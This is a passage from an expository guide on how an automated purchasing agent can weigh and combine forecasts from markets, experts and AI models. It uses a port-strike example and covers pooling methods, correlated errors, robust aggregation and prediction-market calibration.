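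Records assembled after the fact have a subtler selection problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because the question could not have resolved to yes before 2026. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

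Overlapping questions make a record look longer than it is. Suppose a source makes 91 forecasts of port strikes, covering seven ports in each of 13 coast-wide contract negotiations. To adjust for the overlap, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by a "design effect", which for groups of equal size is 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between ports in the same negotiation, the design effect is 4, and the 91 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 23 independent ones. If the ports always strike together, they provide only as much as 13. Likewise, sixty daily prices before one dispute can be checked against only one outcome.

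Overlap between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 facing many questions about US politics in 2025, most of which depend on an even presidential race. A forecaster who gives 50% on twenty such questions scores 0.25. One who picks a winner and gives 95% to every outcome that would follow from that win scores 0.0025 if the guess is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. The gambler does much worse on average but beats the cautious forecaster half the time, and with enough gamblers in a competition, one of them will probably finish first. The agent can avoid this problem by treating all questions that depend on one event as a single result.

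Even a fair record goes out of date when a market loses its best traders or a company updates its model. Paleka and colleagues note that most AI providers keep the weights of a named version fixed after release, but the instructions given to the model can change. The usual correction is to discount old results, which limits how much an agent can learn from the record. If each result counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless record estimates the rate no more precisely than 39 equally weighted cases would. The discounted cases never add up to more than 20, so in the beta-binomial example above the agent's initial guess would always keep at least half the weight.

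A good record in one field may not carry over to another. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that the same people were calibrated differently on events with a fixed date than on events with a variable one. This is a reason to keep separate records by domain and by horizon (how far ahead the source is forecasting). Each record will be shorter, but the agent can use the source's overall record as the initial estimate for each.

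The hardest case is a source that builds a good reputation on small matters and then uses it to deceive on a large one. Suppose a carrier owns a freight newsletter that has published 200 honest forecasts about minor delays, with an average Brier score of 0.050. It then publishes a false 90% forecast of a port strike, and dozens of agents pay to reroute through the carrier's port. The newsletter's average rises only to 0.054. Weighting each forecast by the money at stake would expose the lie, but only after agents had acted on it. Beforehand, an agent can ask how many of the 200 forecasts the carrier could have profited from faking. If there were none, the record is evidence of skill but not of honesty when money is involved.

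### Testing experts on questions with known answers

An agent doesn't always have to wait for a track record to build up. In Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts test experts with "seed questions" from the experts' own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease.

In the procedure that Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, an expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, about one true value in ten should fall outside the 5-to-95 range. Over ten quantities, such an expert would still have three or more values fall outside 7% of the time by chance, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The expert's accuracy score is a p-value of this kind, although the full test also checks how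 the values fall on either side of the median.

The model multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff, and weights the others in proportion to the product. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered thirteen seed questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight.

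The evidence for Cooke's weights has improved. In an early comparison, they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same questions and formula to set the weights and to judge them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights using about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed from one another by far more than luck could explain. Of 530 experts, about three quarters would fail the accuracy test at the usual 5% level.

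The weights can still be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recomputed the weights for every set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to one. Most of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used ten seed questions, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the method probably needs more than ten to perform well.

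A track record tells an agent less when its questions overlap. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. When one surprise affects many answers, good experts miss them together. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should reject 5%.

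When an agent tests a source, the choice of questions matters most. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, and their scores on those questions do not predict their performance in their own field, so the agent should test a freight forecaster on questions about freight. Experts' ratings of each other cannot replace this test. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which such ratings reflected experience and publications but not performance.

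*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapted the idea to language models answering multiple-choice exams. It replaced the p-value with the average logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and scored each model separately in each subject. With three similarly strong models, weighting made little difference. With seven models of mixed quality on the harder exam, weighting raised accuracy to 88%, compared with 84% for equal weights and about the same as the best single model. Using one weight per model across all subjects gave 87%, so separate records for each subject helped a little.

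A test of an AI forecaster needs events that the model has not already read about, so the seed questions should settle after the model's release. A market is harder to test this way, because the agent cannot make traders answer its questions and has to work with existing prices.

### Changing the weights after every outcome

Multiplicative weights is a method for an agent that consults the same sources again and again. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, set it out as follows. Every source starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. It then learns what following each source would have cost, on a scale from −1 to 1, and updates every weight:

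new weight = old weight × (1 − η × cost)

The learning rate η is at most one half. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the market's 35% forecast of a strike and its own 10% forecast, and uses squared error as the loss. If a strike happens, the market's loss is 0.42 and the agent's is 0.81. With η at 0.1, the market's share of the weight rises from 50% to 51%.

These small steps add up to a guarantee. After T rounds with n sources, for every source i,

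agent's expected total cost ≤ total cost of i + η × (sum of the absolute costs of i) + ln(n)/η

An agent's regret is its total loss minus the best source's total loss. Setting η to √(ln n / T) keeps regret below 2√(T ln n). For losses between 0 and 1, *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) gives a sharper bound of √(T ln n / 2). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) restates the standard result that no method can make regret grow more slowly than √(T ln n) against an adversary.

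If losses are never negative, the total weight shrinks each round in proportion to the agent's expected loss, so an agent that loses heavily ends with a small total. But the total can't be smaller than the weight of the best source, which stays large if that source has done well. The agent therefore cannot do much worse than the best source. This argument holds even if sources copy each other or change without warning. It also holds if an opponent who knows the weights chooses the losses, provided the opponent cannot foresee the random pick.

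In money terms, the guarantee is much weaker over a short run. Suppose the agent has four sources and a cost of 1 stands for the $200,000 strike loss, so that rerouting costs 0.2. Over 10,000 decisions, the sharper limit allows an average regret of about $1,700 per decision. Over 100 decisions, it allows about $17,000 per decision, or $1.7 million in total. A source could give good advice 99 times and cause a $200,000 loss on the hundredth, and the regret would still be well below that total.

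The limit on total regret grows with the largest possible loss. If one of the hundred decisions could cost $20 million, a loss of that size is now scored as 1, the limit rises to $167 million, and an ordinary $200,000 loss barely changes the weights. The guarantee also compares the agent only with its best source, which may be poor. For a single port-strike decision, the limit is $167,000 more than the best source's advice would have cost, whereas an agent that ignores all four sources and reroutes will never pay more than $40,000.

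## How should an agent combine sources that may share errors?

Suppose the purchasing agent consults a third source, an AI forecasting model that gives the strike a 15% chance. The agent now has its own estimate of 10%, the market's 35% and the model's 15%. How it should combine them depends partly on how much evidence they share, which it can't tell from the numbers alone.

### Two ways to average

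The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives (10 + 35 + 15)/3 = 20%, which is the break-even point for rerouting. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds. Here they are −2.20, −0.62 and −1.73, and their average of −1.52 corresponds to a probability of 18%, so the agent leaves the shipment alone. If an event has more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool raises each source's probability for an outcome to the power of that source's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to one.

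The linear pool's squared error always equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from the pool. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to work from 1994. The average squared distance here is 0.012, so the pooled forecast of 20% will have a squared error 0.012 lower than the average of the three sources, whether or not the dockworkers strike. Its error may still be higher than that of the best source.

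*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares pooling methods by the properties they satisfy. The third method it considers, multiplicative pooling, includes the earlier method of adding the sources' log-odds and subtracting the base rate's log-odds once for each source after the first.

| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all sources hold identical opinions, the pool adopts them | Yes | Yes | No |
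| The pooled chance of an event depends only on the sources' chances for that event | Yes | No | No |
| News that every source hears has the same effect before or after pooling | No | Yes | No |
| News that one source hears has the same effect before or after pooling | No | No | Yes |
| Events that every source considers independent stay independent | No | No | No |

The second property matters if a lockout would also close the port. Suppose one source gives 18% to a strike and 2% to a lockout, and another gives 2% and 18%. Both put the chance of a closure at 20%, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool also gives 20% if the agent pools the closure probabilities directly, but it gives 13% if the agent pools the three outcomes (strike, lockout, neither) and then adds the first two. An agent that uses the logarithmic pool should therefore decide which event matters before it combines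 the forecasts.

The linear pool gives different results depending on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose news arrives that the wage talks have collapsed, which is four times as likely if a strike is coming as if it isn't. Updating the linear pool's 20% on this news gives 50%, but updating each of the three sources' probabilities first and then averaging gives 47%. The logarithmic pool gives 47% in either order.

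The first property is right only when the sources share their information. Dietrich and List argue that if a panel of climate experts all reach 90% from different private evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%.

### When to push an average outward

Extremizing means moving an average further from 50%, for example by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above one. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses two coins to show why the right amount depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then flips it. If it lands heads, the chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3. If two forecasters both report 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the correct combined probability is still 2/3. If they each saw a different flip of that coin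 land heads, the correct combined probability is 4/5. The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

For rare events, the direction of the adjustment matters as much as its size. Satopää and Ungar (2015) recommend moving the average away from the base rate instead of away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, moving the logarithmic pool's 18% away from 50% gives 9%, while moving it away from the 5% base rate gives 31%. All three sources put the probability of a strike above the base rate, so if they have separate evidence, the agent's estimate should be higher than 18%, but a standard extremizing formula would lower it.

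*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives random error as a second reason to extremize. A forecaster aiming at 2% has far more room to err upward than downward. If two forecasters miss 2% by 1.5 in log-odds, one in each direction, they report 8.4% and 0.5%, which average 4.4%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 2%, so the logarithmic pool needs this correction less.

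Averaging helps even when the forecasts are repeated runs of one AI system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a system built on GPT-5.1 cut its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a large gain from averaging five runs and a modest further gain from averaging fifteen. That system then matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, after Platt scaling, a linear recalibration in log-odds that can move forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Repeated runs of one system mostly share their evidence, so extremizing them in this way is justified only if the system is underconfident. An agent should decide how much to extremize by fitting the adjustment to questions with known outcomes, as it would any other recalibration.

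### Ten sources can be worth two

The value of an average depends on how far errors cancel. Suppose N sources have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation c. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N−1)cσ²] / N² = σ² [1 + (N−1)c] / N

An average of M independent sources would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, the number of independent sources that would do as well:

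M = N / (1 + (N−1)c)

Ten sources with c = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A thousand count as just under 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the design effect, the same divisor that reduced the effective size of the record of overlapping port forecasts in the last section.

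The formula accounts for scatter but not bias. If every source overstates the chance of a strike by ten percentage points, so does their average, however many there are. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that averaging repeated samples from one language model cannot remove that model's bias on a question.

The effective number also settles how far to extremize, under some assumptions. Suppose the sources are calibrated and equally informative, and their log-odds follow normal distributions with the same spread before strikes and non-strikes. Let c now be the correlation between two sources' log-odds among disputes with the same outcome. Bayes' rule then gives

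combined log-odds = base rate + M × (average log-odds − base rate)

with the base rate also in log-odds. For the three estimates of 10%, 35% and 15%, the result is:

| Correlation c | Effective number | Combined estimate | Reroute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 79% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 31% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 21% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | No |

The decision flips at a correlation of about 0.87. So the plain logarithmic pool is right when the sources add no information to one another, but here it is too cautious if they add even a little.

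### AI forecasters that fail together

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Each copy started with $100 and saw the current price before it traded. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favored the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%. Accuracy stayed flat as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40.

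To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the answers raters liked. This stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. It also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so the training improved individual traders even though it made a crowd of them less useful. Mixing different model families cut the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which probably inflates shared errors, and none concerned a future event.

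In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability for each of 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the probability of "yes" on average. Spiro estimated that the three together were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters; the formula above gives 1.2.

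These correlations reflect unpredictable outcomes as well as shared mistakes. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must come from this kind of unpredictability. Averaging the three models will do little to improve their Brier score because their errors are so correlated, but it doesn't follow that a better forecaster could avoid all the errors they share.

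Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the community forecast before the launch with the first one after the start of February 2023. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, but movement toward the eventual outcome explained the shift. The remaining effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Two months was also little time for habits to change, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. The result therefore gives an agent little assurance that today's human forecasts are independent of AI ones.

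Because models' forecasts overlap so much, adding an unusual model can improve a combined forecast more than adding a slightly more accurate one. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best division used four of the models. Dropping Grok 4, only the third most accurate alone, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best mixture and scored it on the same questions, and they give no confidence intervals, so the size of Grok's advantage is uncertain.

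A poor combination of sources can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### A crowd of models against a market

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 language models on 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money market. The models had no internet access, but some could have seen the outcomes in their training text, known as contamination, so Douven separated out 94 questions that settled after every model's training data ended.

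Contamination made the large models look much better than the small ones. On the original 208 questions, the average of ten large cloud-hosted models scored 0.254 and the average of five small ones 0.345, a gap of 36%. On the 94 clean questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, a gap of 9%. An agent that chose its sources using the contaminated record would have selected them partly for memorized outcomes, which don't help forecast new events.

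| Method, all 15 models, clean questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with learned weights | 0.241 |
| Linear pool | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Logarithmic pool | above 0.343 |

The three simple methods did worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The logarithmic pool did worst because it gives extra influence to extreme forecasts, which were often wrong. Douven attributes the success of the learned weights to differences in the models' errors. Across the 15 models, the size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and hardly at all with its accuracy.

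The regression may instead have mainly learned to stay near 50%. One formula that Douven recovered from a similar learned method subtracts one model's probability from another's and converts the difference into a forecast that always lies between 27% and 73%. It scored 0.243, almost as good as the regression. This supports the earlier advice to recalibrate sources before combining them.

The market did far better than the models. On the 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266, and Manifold's prices as of August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, scored 0.132 (lower is better). Matching the date removes most of the market's advantage from later news, but traders could still look things up, so the comparison is less informative about AI systems that search.

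### The median and its limits

Suppose the carrier on the alternative route gains control of the forecasting model and makes it report 95% instead of 15%. The linear pool rises from 20% to 47% and the logarithmic pool from 18% to 51%. The median, the middle of the three reports, rises only from 15% to 35%, but that is still enough to make the agent reroute. As long as corrupted sources are a minority, the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted reports, but here that range includes probabilities on both sides of the agent's threshold for rerouting.

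With nine sources, four corrupted ones can push the median as far as the highest honest report. Five can move it anywhere, because the attacker then controls the middle report. Adding sources does not fully protect the agent even when fewer than half are corrupted. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (2022) bounds the median's error when honest reports scatter independently around the truth. One part of the bound shrinks as sources are added, but the other depends on the share of sources that are corrupted and does not shrink if that share stays the same.

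A related method drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) proves that this minimizes worst-case regret for absolute errors when at most k experts are adversaries, provided that adversaries make up a small enough share of the experts and the honest experts are alike in certain respects. With three sources and one possible adversary, the method gives the median.

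Both methods count sources, so they fail if one carrier owns five of nine newsletters, or if five honest newsletters repeat the same false story. The agent should group sources by owner and by the origin of their information before it takes a median. The median protects against unreliable outliers but also ignores well-informed ones. If only the market's traders know about a breakdown in the talks, a median of 15% ignores the market price, the only source that reflects it.

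### Letting sources stake money on their forecasts

An agent that cannot see what its sources know can ask them to bet. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each source submit a forecast and a wager, then use the wagers as weights. After the outcome, a source that wagered w receives

w × (S − B − kw)

where S is the score of its forecast, B is a benchmark computed only from the other sources, and k is a constant. The source cannot influence B, so it does best by reporting its true probability. If it expects to beat the benchmark by A, its best wager is A/(2k), or nothing if A is negative. A source that expects an advantage of 0.04 therefore stakes twice as much as one that expects 0.02. If they forecast 35% and 15%, the weighted linear pool gives 28%. Unlike multiplicative weights, which follow past losses, these weights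 can change with each question.

In one experiment, four copies of a medical language model answered research questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant abstract. Combining their answers with equal weights gave 72% accuracy. Combining them through wagers gave 87%, close to the 88% achieved by a central system with access to every copy's internal state. When four different models took a general-knowledge test without private documents, wagers also reached 87%, about the same as the best single model. Betting helped most when one source had information the others lacked and could detect that advantage.

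The proof of honesty assumes that a source cares only about the payout, so a carrier that earns more from rerouted freight than it can lose on a wager still has a reason to lie. Wagers also reward accuracy rather than independence, so a source that expects to score below the benchmark stakes nothing, even when its errors would offset those of the others.

### Estimating overlap from past errors

An agent can measure overlap if it has kept several sources' forecasts on the same settled questions. Spiro's method subtracts the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast and correlates the resulting errors. Here are five disputes forecast by a newsletter and an AI model:

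| Outcome | Newsletter | Error | AI model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 10% | +0.10 | 20% | +0.20 |
| No strike | 30% | +0.30 | 10% | +0.10 |
| No strike | 20% | +0.20 | 30% | +0.30 |
| Strike | 40% | −0.60 | 50% | −0.50 |
| No strike | 50% | +0.50 | 40% | +0.40 |

The errors have a correlation of 0.95, mostly because of the one strike, to which both sources gave a low probability. Among the four disputes without a strike, the correlation is 0.53. To combine the two sources by Bayes' rule, the agent should correlate their log-odds separately for strikes and non-strikes, because the rule depends on whether the sources are independent given the outcome.

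Five disputes are far too few to estimate the correlation. Even with 30 disputes and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.17 and 0.73. For the three estimates of 10%, 35% and 15%, that range gives an effective number of independent estimates between 1.2 and 2.2 and a combined probability between 23% and 56%. The agent would reroute at either end of the range, so it can act without knowing the correlation precisely.

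Sometimes the agent knows about an overlap without any record. Suppose a newsletter and an AI model both repeat the market's 35%. If the agent treats the three figures as independent evidence on top of a 5% base rate, it reaches 98%. The right answer is still 35%, because the copies add no new information.

Partial copying is harder to spot. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists earlier results in which the best language model on a forecasting benchmark improved its score from 0.136 to 0.122 when it was given the human crowd's forecast. Access to that forecast makes the model a better source, but its agreement with the crowd then confirms very little. If a model given the market's 35% adds its own evidence and reports 45%, the 45% already includes the market's evidence. An agent that trusts the model should adopt 45%. Counting the market's 35% again as a separate source would raise the agent's estimate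 to 89%. The agent can find out what the model contributes by requesting a second forecast made without access to market prices.

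## How accurate are prediction-market prices as probabilities?

Several calculations so far have assumed that strikes follow a 35-cent price 35% of the time. Researchers have checked assumptions of this kind against hundreds of millions of trades. They find that prices are usually informative, but that the same price can correspond to quite different frequencies depending on the contract's subject, the time left until settlement and the exchange.

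### Prices and traders' beliefs

Suppose "Yes" contracts on a strike cost 35 cents and the matching "No" contracts cost 65 cents. Each pair costs a dollar, so 35% of the money staked backs a strike. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what follows if traders care only about expected profit and stake their whole trading budgets. Everyone who thinks a strike is more than 35% likely buys "Yes" and everyone else buys "No", however slightly they disagree with the price. The price therefore shows only that 35% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 35%. The traders' average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p² for a price p, or between 12% and 58% in this case. It is near 12% if most traders are sure there will be no strike and the rest put the chance just above 35%, and near 58% if most put the chance just below 35% and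 the rest are certain of a strike.

In their reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) assumed more cautious traders, who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. At price p, a trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q buys y(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts, so a small disagreement with the price leads to a small purchase. The price then equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. When they tried other degrees of caution, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average, with the largest gaps near 0 and $1. Less cautious traders pushed prices toward 50 cents, which would make contracts on unlikely events overpriced.

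Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft of Manski's paper, called the dispute something of a red herring. Supporters of these markets say that prices predict events well, and a price can do that without matching traders' average belief. The purchasing agent likewise needs to know how often strikes follow a 35-cent price, which it can learn only from outcomes.

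### Why a wrong price can last

Traders are likely to correct a wrong price only if they can profit by doing so. Someone who accepts an offer on Kalshi pays a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 35 cents the fee is 1.6 cents, so a trade is profitable on average only if the true chance is above 36.6% (for buying "Yes") or below 33.4% (for buying "No").

Traders can also lose interest on their money while they wait for settlement. Suppose a strike is impossible, but the contract settles in a year and "Yes" trades at 4 cents. Betting against the strike costs 96 cents and returns a dollar at settlement. At 5% interest, 96 cents in a bank would grow to slightly more than a dollar over that year, so traders have no reason to push the price lower unless the exchange pays interest on their stakes. This effect shrinks as settlement approaches.

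A third obstacle is a thin order book, which *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as one with so few outstanding orders that a small number of trades can move the price a lot. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows a Kalshi order book from May 2025 for a contract on whether monthly US inflation would exceed 0.3%. The best offer to sell "Yes" was 32 cents, with only $33.60 worth available at that price, and the best bid was 28 cents. Kalshi's page displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, but buying a single contract at 32 cents would have changed the display to 32%.

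Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, in 600 Polymarket markets. Half the spread, or the distance from the midpoint to the best offer, was typically about 4% of the price (2 cents) for contracts between 40 and 60 cents, and 13% to 18% for contracts below 10 cents. On a 5-cent contract that is less than a cent, but it makes it much harder to tell a 4% risk from a 6% one.

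### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. They took the last price before closing and one price a day for up to ten days before that. Counting both sides of each trade, they had 313,972 prices. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents, so their results apply to the more active part of the exchange.

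Prices became more accurate as closing approached, but they showed a clear favourite-longshot bias. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, including fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Even a small forecasting error can cause a large percentage loss on a cheap contract, because the error is a large share of the price. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data converts a price of 5 cents into a probability of about 3.4%, 35 cents into 34.5% and 95 cents into 96.5%. A purchasing agent with a threshold of 20% can ignore corrections of this size, but an agent that insures against rare disasters can't, because 3.4% is about a third less than 5%. There is less evidence for the middle of the line than for the ends, since only about 3% of the prices were between 31 and 40 cents.

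Disagreement among traders alone does not explain the bias. In a model where traders disagree but are right on average, people who post offers and wait for others to accept them should profit on cheap contracts, but on Kalshi they lost money too. The model fitted the data only when Bürgi and colleagues assumed that traders' average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume and was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts. It was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, so a correction based on old data may be too large.

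### Calibration slopes

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measures how calibration varies with subject and time to settlement, using 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. It uses the straight-line recalibration in log-odds described earlier. If the constant is near zero, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

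The table gives some of Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last column adjusts a price of 35 cents using the slope for two days to a week before settlement, with the constant set to zero.

| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 2 days to 1 week left | Over 1 month left | 35 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 24% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 34% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 33% |
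| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 34% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 32% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 34% |

For politics, multiplying the log-odds of 35% (−0.62) by 1.83 gives −1.13, or 24%. The same calculation turns a 70-cent price into 83%. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45.

Political prices were the worst calibrated of the six subjects but still very informative. They had the best Brier score, 0.119 compared with 0.185 for sports, because they distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Calibration error accounted for only 0.024 of that score.

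Bürgi and colleagues, by contrast, found a weaker pattern in politics than in most other subjects. The two studies overlap in platform and period, so they probably disagree largely because they count prices differently. Le weights every contract traded equally, which lets a few very large trades dominate the slopes. When Le counted each trade once, the political slope for two days to a week before settlement fell by 0.54, to about 1.29. With that slope, a price of 35 cents corresponds to a probability of 31% instead of 24%. Bürgi and colleagues took one price per contract per day. That is closer to what an agent does when it looks up a price at an arbitrary moment, so the smaller correction suits it better.

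Even the smaller correction is uncertain. Thousands of trades on one election share one outcome, and accounting for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger. Roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes then turned out to be noise. Le's model also predicted poorly when estimating slopes for a subject missing from its data. That is a problem for the purchasing agent, because labor disputes are not one of the six subjects.

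Broad time categories can hide sharp changes in calibration just before a market closes. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from spring 2026. Prices were well calibrated between 30 minutes and four hours before the close. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slopes were 1.6 for basketball, 2.1 for baseball and 4.6 for hockey, and hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi also found that contracts on several games at once cost more than the product of the separate prices, even when those prices were well calibrated. An agent that needs the chance of two strikes together should be wary of reading it from a combined contract.

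### When the same trades give opposite answers

The largest study of Polymarket, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), shows how much the method of averaging matters. It uses 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what buyers would have earned, before fees, by holding every purchase until settlement.

| How the study averages returns | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
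|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An "event" is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. A race with thirty candidates counts thirty times in the first row and once in the third. Cheap contracts did worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money, which is why the first two figures are negative. The dollar-weighted loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

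These losses are much smaller than the 60% on Kalshi. Fees explain only a little of the difference, since they come to about 7% of the price of a 5-cent contract. Weighting probably contributes too, because Bürgi and colleagues gave a 1-cent price as much weight as a 9-cent one, and the cheapest contracts can lose the largest share of their price. The disagreement matters less to an agent that wants a probability, because the average Polymarket price below 10 cents was within a quarter of a percentage point of the observed frequency under all three methods. With each contract weighted equally, the heaviest losses came at prices of 20 to 25 cents, closer to the purchasing agent's threshold.

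Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also tested two of the obstacles to correction, fees and the cash sellers must tie up. Cheap contracts lost money even in markets with no reported fee, and they lost slightly more in events where the exchange lets sellers tie up less cash. The comparison is between different events, so it cannot isolate the effect of either obstacle, but it suggests that removing them would not remove the bias.

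The bias also varied by subject, from clearest in politics and crypto to absent in sports. In weather markets, cheap contracts lost 25% when contracts were weighted equally but gained 25% when they were weighted by dollar amount.

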